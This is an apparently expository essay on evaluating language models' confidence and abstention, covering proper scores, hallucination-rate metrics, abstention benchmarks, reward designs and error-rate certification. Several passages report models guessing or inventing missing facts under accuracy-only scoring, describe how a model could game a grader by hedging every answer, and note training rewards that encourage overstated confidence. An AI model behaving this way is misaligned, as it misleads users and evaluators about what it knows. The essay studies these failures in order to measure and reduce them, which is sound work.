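A good objection to all the proper scores is that many operators will never read a confidence as a probability. They will collect marked cases, try different thresholds and keep the one that works best, so the confidences only have to put the cases in the right order.

With L = 9, for example, an operator who can see the outcomes of the ten cases would set the threshold just above the rank-4 error, at 0.85 for A and 0.997 for B. Both systems then answer three cases, get them all right and score 0.3 per case, so the large difference in BAS between A and B doesn't affect this operator. Estienne and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may not be appropriate for someone who will find the threshold empirically and doesn't need confidence that works as a probability.

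Worse, the scores can hide the ranking quality that such an operator needs. A's confidence carries some information, since its three highest-ranked answers are all correct, while the model that always states 0.80 gives none. Yet their BAS is almost equal, at 0.484 and 0.478, and the constant model has the better Brier score. A loses most of what it gains from its ordering because it is underconfident on the lower-ranked answers.

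*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* notes that every strictly proper score splits into two parts, one for calibration and one for how informative the confidence is. It suggests estimating them by scoring the system as it stands, recalibrating it on marked cases, and scoring it again on other marked cases. The improvement estimates the loss from poor calibration, and the second score reflects how informative the confidence ranking is.

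Fitting isotonic regression to the ten cases raises both A and B to a BAS of 0.570 and leaves the constant model at 0.478. A and B now tie, as they should for an operator who will tune the threshold, and both score clearly higher than the constant model, which does not rank the cases. Fitting and scoring on the same ten cases inflates the scores of A and B, so a real test needs separate data.

The first score still matters if anyone will use the confidence without recalibrating it. A company that sells a model to many hospitals can't tune a threshold for each one, and a hospital with few marked cases has little data for tuning its own, especially near a strict threshold, where errors are rare. A doctor who sees "99%" on a screen won't recalibrate it either.

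## Scoring language models that may say "I don't know"

A language model can decline a question in plain words, without any confidence score or threshold. The evaluator then has to score correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Developers train and select models partly by their test scores, so a scoring rule that favours guessing tends to produce models that guess.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

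Plain accuracy gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". If a model doesn't know someone's birthday, guessing a date gives it a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while abstaining gives it none. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that under this kind of scoring, whatever a model believes about the right answer, some guess has a higher expected score than abstaining.

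They also reviewed ten tests from four influential leaderboards, as of June 2025, to see how common this marking is. Nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, another model rates replies to real user chats from 1 to 10. Its instructions give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help solve the user's problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that may contain factual errors, so even there a plausible invention could outscore an honest "I don't know".

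The guesses begin earlier, when a model learns to predict the next word of its training text. Kalai and colleagues show that such a model can serve as a classifier, which labels a statement valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. The model's rate of false statements is then at least about twice the classifier's error rate. Spelling and grammar are easy to classify because they follow patterns, but birthdays are hard because no pattern connects a name to a date.

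For arbitrary facts like these, the proof implies that the error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts in the training text that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

This bound applies to a model whose probabilities match its training text. Later training can break that match by teaching the model to decline, and a model that always declines never states anything false. The theorem therefore explains why models start out guessing, but not why they still guess after years of work on the problem. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests, because methods that reduce false answers also reduce accuracy, which lowers a model's score on leaderboards.

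That description of the incentive seems right, though the incentive's strength is hard to measure. A lower accuracy score doesn't always prevent a release, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate than the older o4-mini on SimpleQA, the set of 4,326 short factual questions.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Evaluators have long subtracted points for errors, but usually without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues propose *open rubrics*, test questions that include the scoring rule. For a penalty of 1, the prompt would list the scores for correct answers (1) and incorrect answers (−1), followed by "hence abstain if <50% likely to be correct". When scoring by accuracy alone, evaluators would instruct the model to make its best guess.

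They tested this with four reasoning models on SimpleQA, at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The prompts expressed each penalty L as the equivalent reward for abstaining, t = L/(1 + L). They also tested whether each scoring rule would encourage a developer to adopt a method that reduces errors, using the consistency check described earlier, in which a model abstains if its two answers disagree. Each cell below gives the average score without the check and then with it.

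| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Penalty 1, not stated | Best guess requested (L = 0) | Penalty 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

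The check lowers ordinary accuracy for every model. A developer who looked only at the first column would reject it, although it prevents two to four errors for every correct answer it loses. With an open rubric, the check raises the score at every penalty.

The second column suggests that the check's benefit comes mostly from the penalty, since the check helps all four models once errors lose a point, even if the prompt never mentions the penalty. The comparison at L = 0 is also less impressive than it looks, because the researchers used a different method there. The prompt told the model never to abstain, so it picked the better of its two answers instead of declining.

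Stating the rule has a separate benefit because models change their behaviour in response. At a penalty of 1, stating the rule alone raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22. All four models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but without the check they didn't abstain enough to keep their scores above zero at penalties of 3 and 9.

Asking for a best guess can also reveal knowledge that a cautious model's abstentions normally hide. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46%. GPT-5-mini normally declined 63.2% of the questions, but only 1.5% when asked to guess. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, overtaking o4-mini's, and its error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%.

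Those figures allow a rough check on whether GPT-5-mini had been declining the right questions. About 9% of the extra answers were correct, compared with 43% of the answers it had given unprompted. If its other answers stayed the same, it had held back about 73% of its potential errors and only 27% of its potential correct answers.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal is limited because real users rarely state a confidence threshold. A patient asking about two medicines doesn't say that a wrong answer would be nine times as bad as a right one would be good. A model could learn to be careful when a prompt contains a scoring rule and keep guessing in ordinary conversation. To test whether a model can judge the stakes itself, evaluators could leave the rule unstated and score each question by the harm an error would do, but somebody would have to decide how harmful each error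 is. Evaluators with the resources should run both kinds of test.

### Net score and hallucination rate

The best-known current test that penalises wrong answers, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), lies somewhere between the two. It has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities, which an AI agent wrote from authoritative sources. The test comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that publishes comparisons of AI models. Each model's prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much better.

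The main score is

$$\text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{correct} - \text{wrong}}{\text{all questions}}.$$

Abstentions and partly correct answers count as 0. This is the penalty scale with L = 1. When the test came out in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a program that declined every question would have come fourth.

Scores have risen a lot since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, gives Claude Fable 5.2 a net score of 67 at its highest effort setting, with 79% of answers correct. The new version has 3,000 questions and, according to Artificial Analysis, leaves out those that had become too easy and the 600 that the company had published. Scores on the two versions therefore aren't directly comparable, and most models score lower on the new one.

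The company also reports a *hallucination rate*, which is easy to misread:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly correct} + \text{declined}}.$$

The hallucination rate's denominator leaves out every correct answer. Fable 5.2's accuracy and net score imply that it got about 12% of the questions wrong, and partly answered or declined another 9%. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 12/21, or 57%. About 13% of the answers it gave were wrong, so reading the hallucination rate as the share of its answers that are false overstates that share by a factor of more than four.

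Model A's ten cases show how far the two measures can diverge.

| Model A's policy | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 8 | 2 | 0 | 60 | 100% |
| Answer at 0.75 or above | 4 | 1 | 5 | 30 | 17% |
| Answer at 0.90 or above | 2 | 0 | 8 | 20 | 0% |

When A answers every question, its hallucination rate is 100% even though 80% of its answers are correct. Any model that never abstains and never gives a partial answer has the same rate at any accuracy below 100%.

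At the other extreme, a model that can answer few questions correctly can get a very low rate by declining often. LFM3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on a phone, has the third-lowest rate on the current version, 8%. On the previous version, Artificial Analysis listed an even smaller model, MiniCPM5-1B, in first place with 1%.

A model with a lower hallucination rate can still give users more false answers for each true one. In the first version, Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% accuracy and a 26% hallucination rate, while Grok 4 had 39% accuracy and a 64% hallucination rate. Leaving partial answers aside, about 58% of the answers Haiku gave were wrong, compared with 50% of Grok's.

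The hallucination rate shows what a model does when it lacks the right answer. A developer who has connected a model to a search engine may care more about this than about accuracy, because the model must detect when to search. Jackson and colleagues recommend models like Haiku for this reason. But the rate should always appear next to accuracy, and a buyer choosing a model to answer questions unaided should look at the share of attempted answers that are wrong.

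The hallucination rate also has an odd effect in the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's overall ranking of AI models. The index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%, and it doesn't use the net score. With the figures above, Fable 5.2 earns about 10.04 of these 15 points. If it correctly answered another 30 questions that it had declined, its accuracy would rise to 80% and its net score to 68. But its errors would be a larger share of the questions it didn't answer correctly, so its hallucination rate would rise to 60% and its points would fall to 10.00. The loss is tiny, but no sensible rule should take points away for extra correct answers. A program that declines every question would get 5 of the 15 points.

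Recent gains on the test have come mostly from models knowing more. When Claude Fable 5 set a record in June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed the record to accuracy "rather than low hallucinations". The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 but also answered more often when it was uncertain, which raised its hallucination rate by 14 points to 50%. At a penalty of 1, this is an improvement. A hospital with a penalty of 9 would need nine extra correct answers to offset each extra wrong one, and the net score doesn't show whether Opus 5 achieved that.

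The ranking of some models also depends on setting the penalty at 1. GPT-5 at its high setting had 39% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered about 49% of all questions incorrectly. Haiku's figures imply about 22%. GPT-5 scores higher than Haiku if the penalty is below about 0.8, and lower if it is above that. Jackson and colleagues say that a future version might lower the penalty to 0.5, partly so that a model that declined every question would rank lower. That change would put GPT-5 ahead of Haiku.

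### Questions that have no answer

Every question in SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience has a known answer, so an ideal model would never abstain on them. People also ask questions that nobody could answer without more information. For example, a user might ask how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kg without stating the dog's weight. The model should ask for the weight, however much it knows about veterinary medicine.

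*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 questions, drawn from 20 datasets, that a model should decline to answer. Some have answers that nobody knows, that depend on personal opinion, or that may have changed since the model was trained. Others rest on a false premise, leave out necessary facts, or don't make clear what the user wants. The benchmark also includes answerable questions, so a model can't do well just by declining everything.

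The researchers made some of the unanswerable questions by deleting information from ordinary mathematics and science problems. A word problem about a shopkeeper's apples might become just "How many apples are left?" Their main measure is *recall*, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. Recall does not account for needless abstentions, but they also measured those and found that models made few.

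No model did well on every set of questions. Recall ranged from almost perfect on one set about famous unknowns to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions with missing patient details. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well.

Training models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining. When two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1, were compared with the ordinary models they were built from, abstention fell by 24% on average. It fell even on mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training concentrates on. Giving the models more room to reason generally made them more accurate on answerable questions but led them to abstain on fewer of the unanswerable ones. The models often mentioned the missing information in their reasoning, but then made up a value and gave a definite answer.

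*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) supports that last observation, reporting that large reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. If so, the problem lies partly in what training rewards, and a detector that reads a model's internal activations might catch some of these errors.

The size of the effect is uncertain for two reasons. First, GSM8K, one source of the mathematics problems, has been public since 2021, so a model may have seen the full problem in training and filled in the deleted numbers from memory. That would still be odd behavior with a real user, but it isn't quite the same as inventing the numbers. Second, the tested models, which include GPT-4o and o1, are long out of date. The results for Opus 5 suggest that more capable models still don't automatically become more cautious,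 although those results come from questions that have answers.

A carefully written system prompt raised recall. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness, but a company that can't retrain its model has few other options.

### Did the model decline the right questions?

A prompt can easily make a model abstain more. It is harder to make it abstain on the questions it would have got wrong. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, measure this in two stages. First the model either answers or says "I don't know". Whenever it declines, a second prompt makes it give its best guess, and the evaluator marks the guess. Two fractions then describe the abstentions:

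- the share of all wrong answers, including wrong guesses, that the model held back at first
- the share of all correct answers, including correct guesses, that it gave at first.

The researchers add the two fractions and subtract 1. The result is 1 if the model declines exactly the questions it would get wrong, and 0 if it declines at random, always declines or always answers. For GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, the rough figures above give 0.73 + 0.73 − 1 = 0.46.

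I-CALM is a prompt with three parts: a request for a confidence with each answer, a statement of the scoring rule, and a list of five principles, such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence". In the main test, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and an abstention earned 0.4. Under this scoring, answering is worthwhile when the probability of being right is at least 0.7, which corresponds to a penalty L of 2.3.

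The table gives the results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects. The last column applies the announced payoffs to the reported figures.

| Method | Questions answered | Wrong among those | Errors held back | Correct answers given | Payoff per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 97% | 53% | 5% | 99% | −0.05 |
| Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 22% | 88% | 47% | 0.45 |
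| Threshold on stated confidence | 56% | 32% | 66% | 82% | 0.37 |
| I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 64% | 81% | 0.34 |

Zong and colleagues consider the simple instruction impractical because it makes models decline too much. With it, an older Llama model with 8 billion parameters answered only 0.2% of questions. The objection is fair for Llama, but for GPT-5 mini, the simple instruction earns the most under the payoffs that I-CALM announces. I-CALM earns less than the 0.40 that a model would get by declining every question.

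The disagreement comes from the summary score, which gives equal weight to withholding wrong answers and giving correct ones, regardless of the penalty for an error. I-CALM scores 0.44 on this measure and the simple instruction scores 0.35. An evaluator who knows the penalty should use that penalty to choose between prompts, and use the two-stage fractions to find out why one did better.

I-CALM did best on the other two models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama. On Gemini, it beat both the simple instruction and a confidence threshold while answering nearly the same share of questions. Averaged over the three models, its summary score was 28.7% higher than that of the best alternative that answered as many questions.

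Of the three parts of the prompt, telling models the payoff for abstaining had the largest effect. Asking them to state their confidence stopped them from abstaining indiscriminately, and the principles shifted abstentions somewhat further towards questions they were likely to get wrong. For GPT-5 mini, a threshold on stated confidence did slightly better than the full prompt at the same coverage, and a caller can adjust the threshold without rewriting the prompt.

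### Grading hedged and partial answers

All these scores depend on someone deciding whether a response counts as an answer. "I don't know" is easy to classify. "I'm not certain, but probably Carl Ginet" is harder, because it gives an answer without fully committing to it.

In most tests, another language model makes the decision after reading the question, the reference answer and the response. In the 2025 version of AA-Omniscience, the grader marked each response as correct, partly correct, wrong or not attempted. Its instructions include an example in which a model is asked who first proposed a well-known thought experiment in philosophy. The model replies that it isn't aware of the answer but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is right, but the response is still graded as not attempted because the model said it didn't know.

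Kirichenko and colleagues instead count a response as an abstention if it expresses uncertainty, adds caveats, or answers only part of the question. This suits their purpose, since a useful reply to an unanswerable question often explains what is missing. But a model that added a caveat to every response could reach high recall without distinguishing unanswerable questions from answerable ones, and the problem would show up only in the count of needless abstentions.

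#### How a model could exploit the grader

The most dangerous grading mistake is to count a hedged answer as correct when it is right but as an abstention when it is wrong. Suppose model A began all ten of its answers with "I'm not sure, but". A grader that made this mistake would count eight correct answers and two abstentions, for a score of 0.8 at any penalty. Without the hedge, the same ten answers score −1.0 at L = 9. Training a model with this grading would teach it to hedge every answer.

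This could easily happen by accident, because the grader sees the reference answer and a match may sway it. An evaluator can test for it by grading a sample of hedged responses twice, once with the true reference answer and once with a false one. Whether a response counts as an abstention should not depend on which answer the grader saw. The rule in the thought-experiment example passes this test in principle, since it ignores whether either name is right.

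That rule still leaves a smaller loophole, because a model can offer a guess after "I don't know" without risking a penalty, and a reader in a hurry may act on it. The test's prompt reduces the problem by asking for only the answer, with no explanation, but in a real conversation the model would give the hedge and the guess together. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting responses into correct, wrong and declined is deliberately simple, and that tests should eventually account for phrases such as "I would guess".

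#### Partial answers and unreliable graders

Partial answers raise a similar problem. For a question about the energy content of coal coke, where the reference answer is 24.8, Jackson and colleagues count "25" as partly correct and give it 0 points rather than a penalty. A model that is unsure of the decimal can therefore avoid the penalty by rounding its answer.

The published instructions aren't fully consistent on this point. They count "100.2 million" as correct when the reference is 100 million, but "28.1 million" as only partly correct when the reference is 28 million. They also count "1.5" as wrong when the reference is the software version 1.5.0, even though they describe it as "correct but incomplete". A few such cases won't change the ranking of models whose scores are far apart, but they could matter when two models are a point apart.

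Graders also make mistakes. AbstentionBench's grader, a small Llama model, agreed with human judgments on 88% of a sample of responses. Its errors can't be spread evenly, because recall was close to 0 on some datasets and close to 100% on others, and a grader that misjudged 12% of every kind of response couldn't produce either figure. It probably does worst on ambiguous responses. Kalai and colleagues mention that model graders also sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics, which favours a confident bluff over a short admission of ignorance.

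The grader can also change between versions of a test. Jackson and colleagues picked a Gemini model because it agreed with human grading better than three alternatives, but the current version uses GPT-5.6 Luna. An evaluator comparing two models should use the same grader for both and have people check the hedged responses first.

### Training on these scores

Developers can use the same scoring rules as rewards in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each question several times, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. A common method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), compares each attempt's reward with the average reward for that question.

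Suppose a model attempts a question eight times and gives two correct answers, four wrong answers and two abstentions. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, the average reward is 0.25. Correct answers score 0.75 above that average, while wrong answers and abstentions both score 0.25 below it, so training discourages "I don't know" as much as a false answer.

Kirichenko and colleagues found signs of this in Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Over the whole of training, the models generally became better at abstaining, except when a question left out necessary facts. But the last stage, which rewarded verifiably correct answers, made them worse at abstaining.

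#### Three-way rewards

The obvious remedy is to reward abstention more than an error. Methods such as TruthRL (2025) do this with a three-way reward. If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, the average over the same eight attempts is −0.25. Correct attempts are then 1.25 above the average, abstentions 0.25 above it and errors 0.75 below it. Training therefore encourages correct answers most and favors declining over guessing. If the model instead gets six attempts right, gets one wrong and declines once, the average is 0.625, so training discourages the abstention.

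The model may learn to decline too often. If it declines on all eight attempts, they all earn the same reward, so training can't favor answering, even if the model could have answered correctly. A heavy penalty for errors early in training, when the model still makes many, makes this more likely. Developers who train with such a reward should therefore sometimes force a guess on declined questions, as in the two-stage test, to check whether the model has since learned to answer them.

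#### Rewards that include a confidence score

Another approach avoids the choice between answering and declining. The model always answers and states a confidence s, and the reward is

$$\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - (s - \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}])^2.$$

This is the reward in RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards), which subtracts the Brier score from the reward for a correct answer. The reward also equals 1 − ECUAS<sub>1</sub>, where ECUAS<sub>1</sub> is the bounded score that adds the error rate to the Brier score. If an answer has probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, and the expected reward is then p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its confidence truthfully.

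Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, argue that truthful confidence is the wrong goal if a caller will use it only to decide which answers to accept. Their method, RLSR (Reinforcement Learning for Selection Reward), rewards good ranking instead. It pools 1,536 attempts at different questions and sorts them by stated confidence. Each attempt has a weight that depends on its rank, which is added to the reward if the answer is correct and subtracted if it is wrong. These are the weights given to errors in AURC, the area under the risk–coverage curve. They run from almost 0 for the least confident attempt to 0.7 in the middle and 7.9 for the most confident, so an error in the most confident attempt is penalized about eleven times as much as one in the middle.

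They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, on questions that require combining several facts, some with misleading or incomplete evidence. The table gives the results on similar questions.

| Training reward | AURC | ECE | Accuracy, top 10% of answers | Accuracy, top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.57 | 46.0% | 37.8% |
| Correctness only | 0.56 | 0.56 | 45.5% | 41.8% |
| Correctness and confidence (RLCR) | 0.51 | 0.05 | 53.5% | 50.4% |
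| Confidence ranking (RLSR) | 0.44 | 0.24 | 66.0% | 57.2% |

RLSR has the best ranking, and RLCR has by far the best calibration. Rewarding correctness alone left the model almost certain of its answers, right or wrong. Its average stated confidence was 1.00 on questions that all three trained models got right and 0.98 on questions that all three got wrong. The corresponding averages were 0.45 and 0.39 for RLCR, and 0.89 and 0.52 for RLSR.

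RLSR's advantage shrank on unfamiliar kinds of question but didn't disappear. Its AURC there was 0.41, compared with 0.46 for RLCR and 0.44 for the untrained model. Rewarding only correctness made the ranking worse than no training, with an AURC of 0.47. The three training methods came in the same order in a second experiment, which used mathematics for training.

Like the scores that favour exaggeration, RLSR's reward can encourage overstated confidence. If an answer has probability p of being correct and its rank gives it weight α, its expected reward is (2p − 1)α. Whenever p is above 0.5, stating a higher confidence raises the expected reward by moving the answer up the ranking. Only competition for the top places keeps the order sensible, and nothing keeps the stated confidences accurate, which is consistent with the higher ECE. An operator who will tune a threshold on local data can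 accept that, but a doctor who reads the confidence on a screen would be better off with RLCR.

#### Whether the trained models abstain too much

Luo and colleagues also tested the models on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, with a target of 75% accuracy on accepted answers. All the trained models got 57% to 59% right when they answered every question. The researchers chose each threshold on one half of the data and tested it on the other. No threshold reached the target for the model trained with the correctness-only reward. On the test half, RLCR reached 72.2% accuracy while answering 1.4% of the questions, and RLSR reached 78.9% while answering 3.0%.

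Luo and colleagues present this as evidence that RLSR meets the target and RLCR misses it. But those percentages correspond to 30 correct answers out of 38 for RLSR and 13 out of 18 for RLCR. One more correct answer would have put RLCR above the target too, so the test can't show which method is more accurate. RLSR did accept about twice as many answers.

Either way, the models abstained on at least 97% of the questions, mainly because their confidence still couldn't separate most of their right answers from their wrong ones. If confidence ranked every right answer above every wrong one, a model that gets 58% of the questions right could answer 77% of them at 75% accuracy. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that coverage was low, and suggest stronger models, better confidence scores, or training that maximises coverage at a fixed error rate.

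## Choosing a threshold and certifying the error rate

RLSR met its 75% accuracy target on the medical questions with 30 correct answers out of 38. A system that is wrong 35% of the time would do at least that well about once in twenty tries, so the result doesn't establish that RLSR's true accuracy is at least 75%. An operator who wants to promise users a maximum error rate has to choose a threshold, test it on enough marked cases, and allow for chance in the result.

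### Two datasets and an upper bound

The basic procedure needs two sets of marked cases, both similar to the cases the system will face.

1. Decide what share of accepted answers may be wrong, such as 1%, before looking at any results.
2. On the first set, find the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping the error rate comfortably below that limit.
3. Freeze the model, the prompt and the threshold, and run them once on the second set.
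4. Report the coverage on the second set and an upper bound on the error rate among accepted answers.

Using the same set to choose the threshold and certify the error rate makes the system look better than it is, because the evaluator can pick a threshold above which the system happened to make few errors. Models A and B each got all three of their answers right when the operator set the threshold just above the rank-4 error, but any ranking with its first error in fourth place would give the same result.

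An evaluator who sets the threshold just above the most confident error will report an error rate of zero, even if confidence is unrelated to correctness. Suppose a system is wrong on 5% of cases at every confidence level. If its answers are ranked from most to least confident, an average of 19 correct ones will come before the first error. With the threshold set there, the reported error rate will be zero, but the rate on new cases will be 5%.

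A more common approach is to pick the threshold at which the observed error rate just meets the limit. *When should we trust the annotation?* warns that the error rate on new data can then exceed the limit, because this approach doesn't account for chance variation in the observed rate.

### How many answers to check

Suppose w of n accepted answers in the second set are wrong. The 95% upper bound is the error rate b at which a result this good or better would have only a 5% chance:

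$$\sum_{j=0}^{w}\binom{n}{j}\,b^{\,j}(1-b)^{n-j} = 0.05.$$

Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound. With no errors it simplifies to b = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>, which is close to 3/n when n is large. If 300 accepted answers contain no errors, the bound is about 1%. A bound of 0.1% needs about 3,000 accepted answers with no errors. For the three answers that A and B got right, the bound is 63%.

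Each error found raises the number of answers needed.

| Errors found | Accepted answers needed for a 1% bound | For a 0.1% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 |
| 3 | 770 | 7,750 |
| 10 | 1,700 | 17,000 |

These figures include only accepted answers. At 50% coverage, an evaluator needs 600 cases to get 300 accepted answers, though nobody has to grade the deferred ones.

The smallest test is risky because a good system can easily fail it. A system with a true error rate of 0.5% will make no errors in a sample of 300 accepted answers only 22% of the time. If the test uses 1,700 accepted answers and allows up to ten errors, the same system passes about three times in four.

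### An example from medical trials

*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (Li, 2026) trained a model to read reports of randomized medical trials and say whether a treatment significantly raised an outcome, lowered it, or did neither. The model got 7.3% of 1,218 test questions wrong. Its 975 most confident answers, 80% of the total, contained 25 errors (2.6%), and its 427 most confident answers contained none.

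Li gives no interval for either figure. The formula above gives upper bounds on the error rate of 3.6% for the 975 answers and 0.7% for the 427 answers at the stricter level. A reviewer who accepted 10,000 answers at the stricter level could therefore see up to 70 errors, even though the test found none.

Even a bound of 0.7% is probably too low, because Li fixed the 80% coverage level before the test but chose the 35% level from the test curve, which has a point at every 5% of coverage. A bound that holds at all 20 points at once would be 1.4% for the 427 answers.

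The questions also come from only 333 articles, and a model that misreads an article may get several questions about it wrong. If this clustering halved the independent evidence, the bound would double again to 2.8%. Li rightly resamples whole articles to get intervals for the main results, but at a fixed threshold with no errors, resampling can't help bound the error rate because every resample would also contain no errors.

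The model's own confidence can't replace this calculation. The 966 answers with a confidence above 0.93 had an average confidence of 98.4%, so an operator who relied on the stated confidence would have expected about 15 errors. There were 25, even though this is good calibration by most standards.

### Choosing and certifying on the same cases

Marked cases are expensive, and some methods let an evaluator use the same set to choose a threshold and certify its error rate. The calculation accounts for the threshold having been chosen on that set.

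#### Selection with guaranteed risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) introduced the first such method for deep neural networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. Their algorithm sorts the marked cases by confidence and tries a threshold in the middle. If the upper bound on the error rate is below the limit, it moves to a threshold that accepts more answers; otherwise, it moves to one that accepts fewer. It keeps halving the range, so 5,000 cases take 13 steps. Each bound uses a thirteenth of the allowed chance of failure, so all 13 hold together with the promised confidence, and the guarantee holds wherever the search ends. It assumes that the marked cases and future cases are independent draws from the same source.

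Geifman and El-Yaniv tested it on CIFAR-10 photographs, using about 5,000 to choose each threshold and another 5,000 to check it. With the error rate limited to 1% at 99.9% confidence, the system answered 79% of the second 5,000 and got 0.92% of those wrong. On CIFAR-100, which is harder, it answered 21% with a 2% limit.

The published bounds look too tight. The 1% threshold is based on about 31 errors in 3,911 accepted answers. A system with a true error rate of 1% would make that few errors about 11% of the time, but a 99.9% guarantee allows only 0.1%. The paper's own formula gives a bound near 1.5%. This doesn't affect the theorem, but guaranteeing an error rate of at most 1% with 99.9% confidence would have meant lower coverage.

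#### CIC and COIN

Two methods from 2026 apply the same idea to language models. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) proposes CIC, in which the evaluator lists K thresholds before seeing any outcomes. The evaluator computes a bound on the error rate for each threshold at δ/K, where δ is the allowed chance of failure, and picks the threshold with the highest coverage among those whose bound meets the limit. With probability at least 1 − δ, either no threshold qualifies or the chosen one has a true error rate within the limit. The confidence score does not need to be well calibrated, because the method uses it only to order the answers.

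Dividing δ in this way takes more data. With ten thresholds, certifying an error rate of at most 1% needs about 530 accepted answers without an error instead of 300. Testing the thresholds in an order fixed in advance, starting with the strictest and stopping at the first failure, needs less data because each test can use all of δ. Zong and colleagues describe both approaches for a language model's stated confidence and treat dividing δ as the conservative baseline.

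*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule of the second kind and gives the same guarantee as CIC. It picks the highest-coverage threshold such that the bound meets the limit at that threshold and at every stricter one. Taken literally, this rule could never select a threshold, because a very strict threshold accepts too few answers to certify anything. A 5% bound requires at least 59 accepted answers, so the evaluator has to start at a threshold that accepts enough.

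The experiments on CIC also use all of δ for each threshold. But the procedure Dong and Shinnou published continues after a failure and chooses the threshold with the highest coverage of all those that pass. Their theorem doesn't apply to this procedure. The table shows its coverage on TriviaQA over 100 random splits of the data, with semantic entropy as the confidence signal.

| Model | Errors if it answers everything | Coverage at a 10% limit | Coverage at a 5% limit | Runs with no threshold at 5% |
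|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 94% | 72% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.5% | 83% | 39% | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16.3% | 52% | 24% | 34 |
| Vicuna 7B | 16.9% | 57% | 30% | 99 |

Lowering the Qwen 7B model's error rate from 12.5% to below 5% required withholding three in five answers. COIN can also withhold many correct answers. Under a 15% error limit, it kept an average of 85% of the correct answers from a larger Qwen model with an error rate of about 16.5%, although that average counts a run as zero if it exceeded the limit on the test data.

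Both papers also try a bound based on Hoeffding's inequality, whose margin depends only on the number of accepted answers. It is easy to compute but very loose for rare errors, since certifying 5% takes about 600 answers without an error instead of 59. At the 5% limit, it yielded no threshold in any run for six of the seven models on TriviaQA.

A guarantee that counts "no threshold" as a success can mislead when the model can barely meet the error limit. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, Vicuna 13B got a threshold for the 5% limit in only 14 of 100 runs, and its average test error rate in those runs was 5.5%. In those runs, the model probably made unusually few errors on the cases used to choose the threshold. An operator who keeps drawing new samples until a threshold appears therefore loses the guarantee.

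All these methods also assume that the answers were graded correctly. The TriviaQA experiments counted an answer as correct if its wording was similar enough to the reference, so the limit on the error rate applies to errors by that standard. Evaluators therefore have to audit the labels before using these methods.

#### Conformal risk control

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) gives a weaker guarantee. It bounds the expected loss, averaged over the sets of marked cases the evaluator might have drawn. A procedure that led to a 2% error rate for nine sets in ten and 32% for the tenth would satisfy a 5% limit.

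Conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee than a 95% upper confidence bound, but it allows higher coverage. Suppose confident errors may make up at most 1% of all cases, answered or not. With 1,000 labelled cases, conformal risk control allows a threshold that produces up to nine confident errors, while keeping the 95% upper bound at or below 1% allows only four.

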